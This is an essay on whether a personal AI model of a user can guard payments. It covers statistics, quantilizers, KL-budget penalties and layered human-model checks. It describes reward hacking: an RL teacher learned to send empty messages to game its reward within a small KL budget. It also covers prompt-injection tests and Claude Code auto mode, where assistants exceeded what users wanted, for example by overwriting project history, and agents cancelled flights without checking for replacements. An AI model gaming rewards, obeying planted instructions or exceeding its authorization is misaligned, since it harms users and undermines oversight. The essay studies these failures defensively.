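Suppose someone bet every week for two years, then stopped nine weeks ago. The record has bets in 95 of the last 104 weeks, so a model that weights every week equally puts the probability of a bet this week at about 91%. If the person relapses, the model will classify the bet as typical, just when they might most want someone to question it. Giving recent weeks more weight would help, but the model would also be quicker to classify a bad new habit as typical.

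Branwen thinks gradual change is manageable without solving the general problem of keeping values stable. In his view, a personal model's values only have to drift slowly enough not to matter much within one lifetime, and the model can query the person in uncertain cases. This seems reasonable for slow changes in taste, but a divorce or a diagnosis can change what someone wants in a day.

Preferences also depend on circumstances that the model may not see. If c stands for the circumstances, a model that sees only the request x can at best estimate an average:

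P(wanted | x) = Σ P(wanted | x, c) × P(c | x)

Suppose a user is 90% likely to want to lend £500 to their brother when he has work, but only 10% likely when he is gambling again. If he has work on 80% of the occasions he asks and is gambling on the rest, the user is 74% likely on average to want to lend (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A check that uses this average will probably approve every loan, including those the user would refuse. The fact that he is gambling again may have come up only in a phone call with their mother.

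Sometimes a person has not yet formed the preference that a model is trying to predict. A first-time buyer may have no settled view on whether a garden is worth a longer commute, and may form one only after visiting several houses. A model that confidently predicts the buyer's answer before then is inventing a preference, and if it acts on its prediction it may help to create one. Branwen recognises part of this problem in *Guardian Angels*, writing that a model should help its user to develop their ideals instead of settling for a copy of half-formed ones. But the more the model influences that development, the harder it is to tell whether the preferences it has learned are the user's own.

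### The thin record of rare decisions

In a footnote to *Guardian Angels*, Branwen warns against relying too much on lifelogging, the practice of recording everything one does. Daily life is so predictable that further recordings soon add little information about a person's deeper preferences. People spend little time doing unusual things, and hardly any answering strange hypothetical questions.

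Some rough arithmetic shows how thin the record is. Suppose someone makes five payments a day and buys two houses in sixty years of adult life. Five years of records contain about 9,000 payments. If house purchases are equally likely at any time, the chance that none of the payments is for a house is

e^(−5 × 2/60) ≈ 85%

A payment record with no house purchase also gives little information about how likely one is. If an event never occurs in n independent observations, statisticians can usually conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/n. For 9,000 payments, that limit is 1 in 3,000, or once every 20 months at five payments a day. The record therefore can't rule out that this person buys a house every two years, and the model has to learn from data about other people that almost nobody does.

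These are also the decisions with the most at stake. A false alarm over groceries wastes a minute, but on the day of a house purchase, the buyer could lose the house because of a false alarm or the deposit because of a missed fraud.

A parent may need to make an emergency payment in the middle of the night to a foreign hospital they had never heard of an hour earlier. Their record probably contains nothing like this, and they have little time to explain.

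A change of career causes a different problem. A teacher who opens a bakery will soon be paying for ovens, flour and staff, but the model's years of data come from before the change. The model may flag dozens of legitimate payments before it adapts, and the user may respond by switching it off.

### Asking instead of watching

Branwen's remedy is active learning, in which the model chooses the questions whose answers will teach it the most. He argues that when examples arrive at random, error falls with the square root of their number, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. With well-chosen questions, error can fall exponentially.

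Suppose a user wants a phone call before any transfer above a certain amount, somewhere between £0 and £100,000. A model could ask about £50,000, then about £25,000 or £75,000, halving the range each time. After seven answers, the range is less than £800 wide. Watching payments would narrow it only if some fell near the limit and the user objected to them. Real preferences are more complicated than a single number, so the gain from asking will usually be smaller.

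Branwen already uses a prompt that works along these lines. The model reads an essay or interview, thinks of many questions for its author, imagines several answers to each and asks the most interesting one. Unpredictable answers are valuable because they contain more information. The standard measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to answer i. If it gives "yes" a probability of 99%, asking yields about 0.08 bits on average. If it gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, asking yields 1 bit. Entropy alone isn't enough, because the result of a coin toss is also unpredictable but reveals nothing about the user. So Branwen also proposes measuring how much an answer changes the model's written profile of the user.

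Kamath and colleagues' work on captions provides some indirect evidence that people supply missing information when asked. When people were given the ordinary instructions from an earlier project, they mentioned what was absent in only 2 of 100 captions, and what came before or after in 2. With instructions to include these things, the figures rose to 52 and 44. But instructions from two other projects, which covered counts and positions but not time, didn't increase mentions of time at all. So the right questions must still come from a wallet's developers or its model.

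Answers to hypothetical questions may predict behaviour poorly. Park and colleagues' long interviews, for example, didn't help to predict what people did with real money. This can be an advantage for a security check, because the answers can show what people want on reflection even if they later act differently. Nearly everyone will answer no to "Would you ever want to move your savings because a caller told you to?", including some who will later do it. The wallet can store that answer in case such a call comes.

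### How much text does carry

Text evidently contains much more common sense than it states explicitly, so its limits are easy to exaggerate. GPT-4.5 has never sat on a bus or attended a job interview, yet it estimated Americans' average ratings of behaviour in such settings better than any individual participant did. In the colour tests, large models also recovered facts that writers rarely state.

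Reporting bias may even help with rare decisions. People write far more about buying a house than about buying bread, because a house matters more to them. Guides, forum posts and complaints describe surveys, deposits, completion dates and common problems. A generic model may therefore know the usual steps better than a first-time buyer does, even though the buyer's own record contains none of them. The model would still need to learn what this buyer can afford, whom they trust and when they would want a call. A generic model given a dozen good answers by the user might judge a house deposit better than a personal model trained on thousands of grocery orders, but none of these studies compares the two.

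## Why can harmful behaviour score as normal?

A check for unusual requests will miss harm that looks ordinary. An attacker may copy the user's habits, or the harm may build up over many unremarkable steps. A system trained to behave like a person may also learn to exploit gaps in its model of that person.

### Impostors who copy the user

An attacker who breaks into a user's email account can read years of messages and receipts, the same material a developer would use to train a personal model. The attacker can therefore train a similar model and use it to write requests. Imitating the user's style is probably the easy part, since readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study usually preferred a fine-tuned model's imitation of an author to one by a trained writer.

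The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence an impostor leaves:

KL(impostor ‖ user) = Σ P_impostor(x) × ln [P_impostor(x) / P_user(x)]

This divergence is the average likelihood-ratio score of the impostor's requests under perfect models of both the impostor and the user. If the impostor makes the same requests as the user with the same probabilities, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0, so no check based only on the requests could do better than guessing. If the divergence is 0.1 nats per request, it takes about 69 requests to accumulate 6.9 nats, which is evidence of 1,000 to 1, but a thief may need only one request.

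A thief usually has to change something, because the money must reach an account they control. The retired teacher pays the same few people every month, so a new recipient stands out however well the thief imitates the teacher's emails. The trader pays new wallets every week, so a thief's wallet looks like any other. Imitation is therefore most dangerous for people whose habits are varied.

### Harm that builds up over ordinary steps

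Suppose a scammer uses a fake identity online to persuade a user to send them £200 a week. After a year, the user has sent £10,400. No single payment was large, and the recipient was new only for the first one. A personal model that keeps training on the user's payments will soon rate the next one as typical.

An AI assistant's actions can combine in the same way. Reading a contract, summarising it and emailing the summary to someone are all routine tasks, but together they leak the contract's contents if the recipient works for a competitor.

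Adding up surprisal over the whole sequence won't help much, because any particular sequence of ordinary steps is improbable. If a user chooses between two equally likely payments every day for 20 days, there are about a million possible sequences. Each has a surprisal of 20 bits, so surprisal can't show which of them is harmful.

Adding up likelihood-ratio scores works better if the developer has a good model of the fraud. But if each weekly £200 payment scores 0.2 on average, the total takes 35 weeks to reach 6.9, and by then the user has lost £7,000. In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen expects AI systems to get better at complex, long-running attacks, which would make this kind of harm more common.

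### Staying close to a model of people

The remaining problem concerns AI systems that choose their own actions, which developers often train by reinforcement learning. The reward rarely measures exactly what the developers want, so a system that pursues it too hard may do something they would hate. To guard against this, developers penalise the system for straying from a base policy, a model that predicts what people would do.

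Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this safeguard can fail. The penalty is usually the KL divergence between the trained system, π, and the base policy, β, over a whole sequence of actions:

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a₁, …, aₘ) × ln [π(a₁, …, aₘ) / β(a₁, …, aₘ)]

If the system also receives information along the way, the researchers use the largest value that any sequence of observations could produce. Their version sets a limit, or budget, on the total divergence.

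An important advantage of KL divergence as a safeguard is that it becomes infinite if a policy even occasionally takes an action to which the base policy gives a probability of 0. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, another common measure, is a much worse safeguard. Limiting this distance still lets some actions become more likely, and these are only the ones that are best for the flawed reward, even if the base policy perfectly copies a trusted person.

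But the base policy is normally an imperfect copy of a person, so a system can be close to the policy without being close to the person. Suppose a user would never email their passwords to a stranger, but an imitator trained on their records gives this a probability of 1/1000. The imitator is still an excellent predictor, since the user's divergence from it is only −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 nats. A system that acts exactly like the imitator has a divergence of 0 from it, but will occasionally send the passwords, so its divergence from the user is infinite.

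### Why the imitator can't rule things out

More training data might seem to solve this. Cohen and colleagues explain why it may not, using an ideal imitator that follows Bayes' rule. The imitator considers many hypotheses about how a person behaves and averages their predictions:

ξ(a | h) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(a | h)

Here ξ is the imitator, a is an action, h is the history so far and ν is one hypothesis. The weight w(ν | h) depends on how plausible the hypothesis was at the start and how well it has predicted the person's actions since.

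One hypothesis might be that a user never sends all their savings to a stranger. Another might be that they do so only once their bank closes. If their bank has never closed, the two hypotheses have made the same predictions, so past data favours neither. When the bank does close, the imitator has to give some probability to both.

The size of this effect depends on the weight each hypothesis starts with. The researchers use Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. If describing the exception about the bank adds 10 bits to the program, the rival starts with 1/1,024 of the original's weight.

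Their main theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before and now does. Let U be the system's reward function (strictly, a utility function over whole histories) and v any level of expected reward below the maximum. Then some policy π earns more than v on average while satisfying

KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) bits

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, so simple rewards and simple events make the limit small. The constant d covers the code for finding a good plan. The last term is the length of a number that the search takes as input, and v can be chosen to keep that number simple.

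The proof makes a modified copy of every hypothesis about the person. Each copy makes the same predictions as the original until E happens, then predicts the reward-seeking plan. If the additions take Δ bits, the copies together hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight. Following the plan therefore produces at most Δ bits of divergence.

The limit doesn't depend on how careful the imitated people were, how much data the imitator has or how long the system runs. Extra data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that are still new, and that number falls extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the unfamiliar road conditions that self-driving cars still encounter after enormous amounts of training.

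The theorem makes strong assumptions. Solomonoff induction can't be computed exactly, and no real language model considers every possible program. The theorem also shows only that a high-reward policy exists within a small budget, not that training will find it. The theorem matters for safety only if policies with nearly the highest possible reward are harmful, a claim the researchers support with earlier work on flawed rewards.

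### What a small budget can buy

Suppose the imitator gives an action a probability of 1/1000 and the system always takes it. The KL divergence for that action is ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. If the action starts a simple pattern, such as never replying to anyone, the imitator soon predicts that the pattern will continue, so repeating the action adds almost nothing to the total. Over 10,000 tokens, 6.9 nats averages about 0.0007 nats per token.

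A developer who looks only at that average would conclude that the system behaves almost exactly like a person. The researchers therefore recommend limiting the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. Even the total can be misleadingly low if the system takes the action only some of the time. Taking it one time in ten adds about 0.37 nats to the total on average, even though the system is then 100 times as likely as the imitator to take the action.

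Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. A system trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The teacher received more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the system had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for diverging from it in each 256-token conversation.

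With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the nats the teacher used went on the first few turns, after which Mixtral predicted more empty messages. With 10 nats, the teacher used most of its budget on the same strategy but only partly succeeded. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

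A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained base model's teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

The experiment supports the claim that a system can, with little penalty, push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. The researchers note that the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its high reward, so the experiment didn't test whether the best strategies tend to be simple. The resulting behaviour was also unpleasant rather than dangerous, and Mixtral is only roughly comparable to an ideal Bayesian imitator.

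For Buterin's wallet, the risk depends on how developers use the personal model. A model that only judges requests typed by its user is less exposed, because nothing has been trained to get past it. If developers reward an AI assistant for proposing payments that the model approves, the assistant may learn which harmful payments the model can't rule out. An attacker who can try many requests without consequences could search for the same weaknesses, which are likely to be greatest in situations the user has never faced, such as buying a first house.

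### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter way to stay close to normal behaviour, called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by how useful they seem, then picks at random from the best fraction q, with more common actions proportionally more likely to be picked. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests using what people are likely to do as the base distribution.

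Restricting the choice to a fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm from action a, which can't be negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) × c(a)

where P is the base distribution and Q is the quantilizer's. If ordinary payments cause an average of £2 of harm, the top 10% can cause at most £20 on average and the top 1% at most £200. Nobody has to know in advance which payments are harmful.

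This is a stronger limit than a KL budget. If an action has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 1/1000 can raise that to at most one in a thousand. A system with a KL budget of 6.9 nats, which is ln(1/q), can raise it to about 55%.

However, how well this bound limits harm depends on the base distribution. If people often make a certain harmful payment, a quantilizer may make it too, up to 1/q times as often. A quantilizer can also amplify an imitator's mistakes. If the imitator gives a 1/1000 chance to something the user would never do, a quantilizer with q = 1/1000 could do it every time.

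Repeated choices weaken the bound further. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes ten separate choices can make a particular combination of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. If the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each action, it is still at most ten times the usual amount. But if the harm comes from the combination, as with the leaked contract, the bound is useless. A developer could restore the factor of ten by applying the quantilizer to whole plans, but would then need a good model of how people behave over the course of a plan.

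Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied another limitation. He divides an action's true value into the measured reward and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k under the human demonstrations, then

average true value ≥ average measured reward − k/q

If the hidden part can be any size in either direction, imitating people has a guarantee but quantilizers don't. If it can be very good but only moderately bad, the best guarantee comes from either imitating people or maximising the reward.

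Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recorded human play. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the measured reward was how far it leaned. Systems that maximised the reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved better true scores than they did. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee covered only one task, a pinball game, and imitation did better there. Carey points out that the programs learned only approximations of the human distribution, so the guarantee may not apply to them exactly.

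### Imitators that ask when they are unsure

Another solution is for the imitator to hand a decision back to the person when it doesn't know what they would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give a version with mathematical guarantees. Their imitator keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the person. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the better ones. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives:

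P_imitator(a) = min P_ν(a), over the leading hypotheses ν

These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person. Suppose one hypothesis gives "pay" 90% and "hold" 10%, while another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator then has a 60% chance of paying, a 10% chance of holding and a 30% chance of asking. If one hypothesis gives "pay" 100% and the other gives it 0%, the imitator always asks.

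Let w be the initial weight of the correct hypothesis about the person. The correct hypothesis stays in the leading set for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The probability of asking also shrinks over time, because the expected sum of its cubes has a finite limit:

E[Σ P(ask)³] ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

Finally, events that would be very unlikely if the person made every decision remain unlikely when the imitator takes over, as long as the correct hypothesis stays in the set. This guarantee strengthens only slowly as the event gets rarer.

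The limits are very loose. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the formula gives a limit of 504 million questions, so the imitator could ask about every one of its first 504 million decisions. It asked far less often in a small simulation, where it had to learn how a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million hypotheses to consider. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. Clients needed a recommendation in only about three-eighths of the steps, so it asked in about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

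The guarantees also hold only if the correct hypothesis is among those the imitator considers. The researchers accept that this is often unrealistic, because no computer model matches a person exactly. They also offer no general way to choose α, which depends on the unknown weight w.

This cautious imitator would fix the problem with the KL penalty. As long as the correct hypothesis is in the leading set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real person does. A system that stays within a KL budget of the imitator therefore also stays within that budget of the person. The 2024 paper sums up this rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". For example, if the user would never email their passwords, the imitator gives this a probability of 0, and no finite budget allows it.

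Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate the leading hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. Branwen also proposes using several fine-tuned models to estimate uncertainty, but copies of one base model trained on the same person's emails would be especially likely to miss the same things.

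He also relies on guarantees for DAgger, an earlier method in which a learner asks a person for corrections. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out that earlier guarantees of this kind assume that situations restart, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. That assumption doesn't hold for a user who loses their savings.

Asking also doesn't help with the fake bank call. The theory guarantees that the imitator rarely does what the person wouldn't do, so it doesn't rule out sending the money, which this person would do.

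### Would a personal model obey planted instructions?

Prompt injection attacks plant instructions in what an assistant reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) traces the problem to models confusing trusted instructions with untrusted data. Google trained Gemini on examples in which the correct response was to ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task. It treats this training as one layer of defence, alongside filters outside the model.

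Branwen conjectures that a model trained to be one person would resist such attacks better than an ordinary assistant. It would already have its own aims, so it would read and judge a planted command the way a person does a phishing email.

Branwen's comparison with phishing is less reassuring than intended, because people do fall for phishing. A personal model's training data will also contain many cases of the user following instructions in an email, such as paying an attached invoice or sending a file to a colleague. Training on these cases could teach the model to follow instructions in plausible emails. Unlike a program with one fixed job, a personal assistant has to follow its user's instructions, so it needs some way to recognise which instructions really come from the user.

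No test seems to have tried the conjecture on a model of one person. The nearest evidence comes from Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*. They fine-tuned three base models only to summarise product reviews, on the theory that a model never trained to follow instructions would ignore planted ones. For comparison, they gave the same training to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. They then hid two kinds of harmless command among the reviews, with 72 commands of each kind.

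| Model | Planted commands obeyed | Similarity to reference summaries (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | 0.29 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 11% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 25% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 0.88 |

The base models obeyed far less often, which gives the conjecture some support. But they were also smaller and worse at the task, so training may not explain the whole difference. Of the three base models, the one that wrote the best summaries obeyed most often. If that pattern holds more widely, a personal model good enough to be useful might also be easier to hijack. Four models are too few to establish this, and GPT-3.5's summaries had an advantage because GPT-3.5 had written the reference summaries.

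Suri and McCrae suggest that base models learn to follow instructions to some extent from the tutorials and how-to guides in their original training data. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) provides stronger evidence against relying on narrow training, because it found that fine-tuning a base model on a single kind of task, such as writing poems or recipes from titles, can make it follow instructions in general. Training on one person's writing might have the same effect.

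A fair test would make three versions of one base model: one fine-tuned on a single person's records, one fine-tuned on the same amount of data from many people, and one trained as an ordinary assistant. Researchers would give all three the same planted commands and genuine user requests, then count how often each version followed each kind. They would need both counts because a model that ignored every instruction would resist every attack but be useless as an assistant.

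## What does such a model add to other safeguards?

A wallet can use a model that is sometimes fooled if other checks catch what the model misses. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* describes an assistant that Buterin built for himself on this principle. The assistant can read his email and Signal messages, and send messages to him, without asking. It can write to anyone else only after he approves the message in a separate window. He suggests a similar arrangement for Ethereum wallets, with up to $100 a day exempt from confirmation. The wallet should also limit the number of transactions and the data attached to them, because a hijacked assistant could use tiny payments to leak private information.

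In Buterin's setup, both the human and the model have to approve risky actions. The human can overrule the model, but only with much more effort or after a delay. Buterin reasons that people get distracted or tricked and don't study databases of past scams, while models make mistakes and attackers can tailor attacks to them. The model he used was generic, so his setup doesn't test what a personal model would add.

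The daily limit also leaves a gap. An attacker who took $100 every day without being noticed would have $36,500 after a year.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Under Buterin's rule, an unwanted request gets through only if the human and the model both miss it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often this happens. If the miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

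joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the person misses 20% of unwanted requests and the model misses 10%. If their misses are independent, 2% of unwanted requests get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points, to 8%, where 0.4 and 0.3 are the standard deviations of the person's and the model's misses. Requiring the person's approval then catches only a fifth of the unwanted requests that the model misses.

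Adding the model increases false alarms, because either check can stop a legitimate request. If the person wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate requests and the model flags 2%, together they stop 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%. With 5 unwanted requests in 10,000, adding the model to the person's review raises the average number caught from 4 to 4.9 if misses are independent, or to 4.6 if the correlation between misses is 0.5. False alarms rise from about 100 to about 300.

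Misses can be correlated even if the person and the model never influence each other, because some frauds are harder for both to detect. This table's figures are invented, and misses are independent within each of the first two rows.

| Kind of unwanted request | Share of the total | Person's miss rate | Model's miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions and wrong addresses | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
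| Fake bank calls | 20% | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The joint miss rate is 5% instead of 2%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. Fake bank calls make up 96% of the requests that get through.

### How often models share mistakes

A developer might use a second model instead of a person, but models tend to make the same mistakes, as they did when predicting social norms. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

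Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A personal model fine-tuned from the same base model as the user's assistant might also share that assistant's mistakes, which would make it a poor check on the assistant.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth when their errors have an average correlation of φ:

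effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Choosing a model from another family helps little. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activations of 15 open models to classify claims as true or false. With one of their two methods, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for models from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), and with the other method it was slightly higher.

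The formula explains why. If the other safeguard has a miss rate of 20% and the model has one of 10%, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate from 6.3% to 5.1%. Halving the model's miss rate to 5% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces the joint miss rate to 4.1%. A wallet's developers may therefore gain more from a more accurate model than from one whose misses are less correlated with the other safeguard's.

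### Do people and models fail differently?

A model's errors are less similar to people's errors than to another model's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave people and models 3,957 problems, including facts to check and AI agents' plans to assess for safety. The correlation between the errors of a group of three people and those of a model was 0.41, while the correlation between the errors of the two models, Sonnet and Gemini, was 0.60.

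*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) found a larger difference when people and four models tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Whether they answered correctly correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between models, and at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, about four times as many as if their errors were independent. Part of this overlap comes from a shared bias, since none of the models called any real photograph fake.

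One fake image showed burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would put burnt food on a plate with good tomatoes. All four models confidently called it real, citing details such as the lighting and textures. People mentioned everyday experience in roughly a fifth of their explanations. The models almost never did, although their training data presumably included plenty of text about everyday things like burnt toast. At least in this test, people supplied the common sense that Buterin hopes a model will supply.

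Developers can't easily prompt a model to make different errors from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts that told models to correct for human errors, argue against the human view or use different information. In prediction tasks, the correlation between the models' errors and people's changed from positive to negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

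Showing people a model's answers can also make their errors more like the model's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, Shi and colleagues' groups were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% when they could see three answers suggested by Sonnet. The researchers don't claim to have proved that the suggestions caused the fall. Still, wallet designers would be wise to have users make their decision before seeing the model's approval.

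The human may add little even if their errors are independent of the model's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with the company's coding assistant. In manual mode, the assistant asks the user before running many commands. In auto mode, the default on several subscription plans since August 2026, another model decides instead. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, and the model blocked 937.

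Anthropic's figures imply that the model and the testers missed the same 110 commands, and that the correlation between their misses was only about 0.09. But requiring both to approve would have cut the model's misses only from 116 to 110, because the testers caught so few. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own files or money. Someone protecting their savings would probably pay more attention, though that wouldn't help against the fake bank call.

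### Limits, simulations and signatures

Buterin's other safeguards don't depend on predicting the user. The table compares them with a model for three versions of the savings transfer.

| Safeguard | House deposit | Planted instruction | Fake bank call | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Holds it | Holds it | Holds it until the user raises the limit | The reason for a payment, and thefts below the limit |
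| Transaction simulation | Displays the correct result | Displays a payment the user didn't expect | Displays exactly what the caller told the user to expect | Who owns the address |
| Second signature from a relative | Needs the relative's approval | Relative can ask about it | Relative can ask who phoned | A relative who is careless or also deceived |
| Language model | Can approve it after reading the solicitor's emails | Can flag that the user never asked for it | Can flag it if the call or its story is in the input | Phone calls, and facts missing from its input |

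A spending limit works the same way however convincing the attacker's story is, whereas a good enough story could fool any model. A relative who approves payments can tell a house deposit from a fraud, which a limit can't, but they may be asleep, and the user may not want them to know about every purchase. If the user holds both keys, requiring a second signature protects against a stolen key but not against a fake bank caller who persuades the user to sign twice. A model's main advantage is that it can consider the circumstances of every payment immediately.

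Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safeguard that combines fixed rules with a generic model. The rules let through harmless actions, such as reading a file, and the model judges the riskier ones. The model receives the user's messages and the assistant's commands, but not the assistant's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. The assistant's arguments and any text an attacker has planted in those files or pages therefore can't sway the model directly, which makes it less likely to make the same mistakes as the assistant.

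A wallet that copied this design would have a problem with the house deposit, because the explanation for it is in the solicitor's emails. The model may flag the deposit if it can't read them, but letting it read emails would also let an attacker send it text.

In Anthropic's tests, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the assistant went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up proposed changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. This small sample suggests that recognising a risky action is easier for a model than working out what the user meant.

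The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Willison would rather run assistants without access to data or tools that could do harm. For example, a wallet could keep most of the savings in an account that the assistant can't use.

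### When to ask the user

A robot that uses a language model can ask a person for help when the right action is uncertain, but it needs a rule for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called KnowNo. For example, a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" might find a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo uses a language model to list possible actions and give each a probability, then keeps every action above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot does it. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

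The program sets the threshold using N earlier situations in which the right action is known. For each situation, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. It then sorts the results from lowest to highest. If the acceptable failure rate is ε, it takes the result q at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and sets the threshold at 1 − q.

With 19 earlier situations and ε = 10%, q is the 18th result. If q is 0.75, the threshold is 25%. A wallet told to "pay Bob" would ask if it gave two addresses probabilities of 60% and 30%, but would pay without asking if it gave them 95% and 3%.

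KnowNo guarantees that, on average, at least 1 − ε of the time, the actions it keeps include the right one. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's plans are right at least that often. The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, because a poor model makes the robot ask for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target (1 − ε) of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, it was right 62% of the time. With GPT-3.5 instead of Google's PaLM 2, plans were still right 87% of the time, but the robot asked for help 86% of the time.

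The guarantee also requires new situations to resemble the earlier ones, so it offers little assurance about a first house purchase. It fails for the fake bank call because the person gives the wrong answer.

A better question might help. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to ask for clarification either asked about every request or asked vague questions. They trained a model with a reward for replies that make the right answer more probable:

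information gain = ln P(right answer | request and reply) − ln P(right answer | request)

By this measure, asking "Did you mean to send £40,000?" is nearly useless, because the house buyer and the fraud victim would both say yes. Asking "Did someone phone you about this today?" is much more useful, unless the caller has told the victim to lie.

In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about programming tasks matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Extra questions often failed to improve the results or made them worse. *LHAW* (2026) argues that an assistant should ask only when the information is worth more than the interruption, and finds that current assistants can't reliably judge this.

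Assistants also fail to ask when they should. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), one assistant asked more often as the user's intent became less clear, up to 63% of the time, but only 50% of the time when the intent was vaguest. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, in which one task was fine to carry out and the other contained a reason to refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. Some models cancelled a traveller's flight before checking that a replacement was available.

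### Approval fatigue

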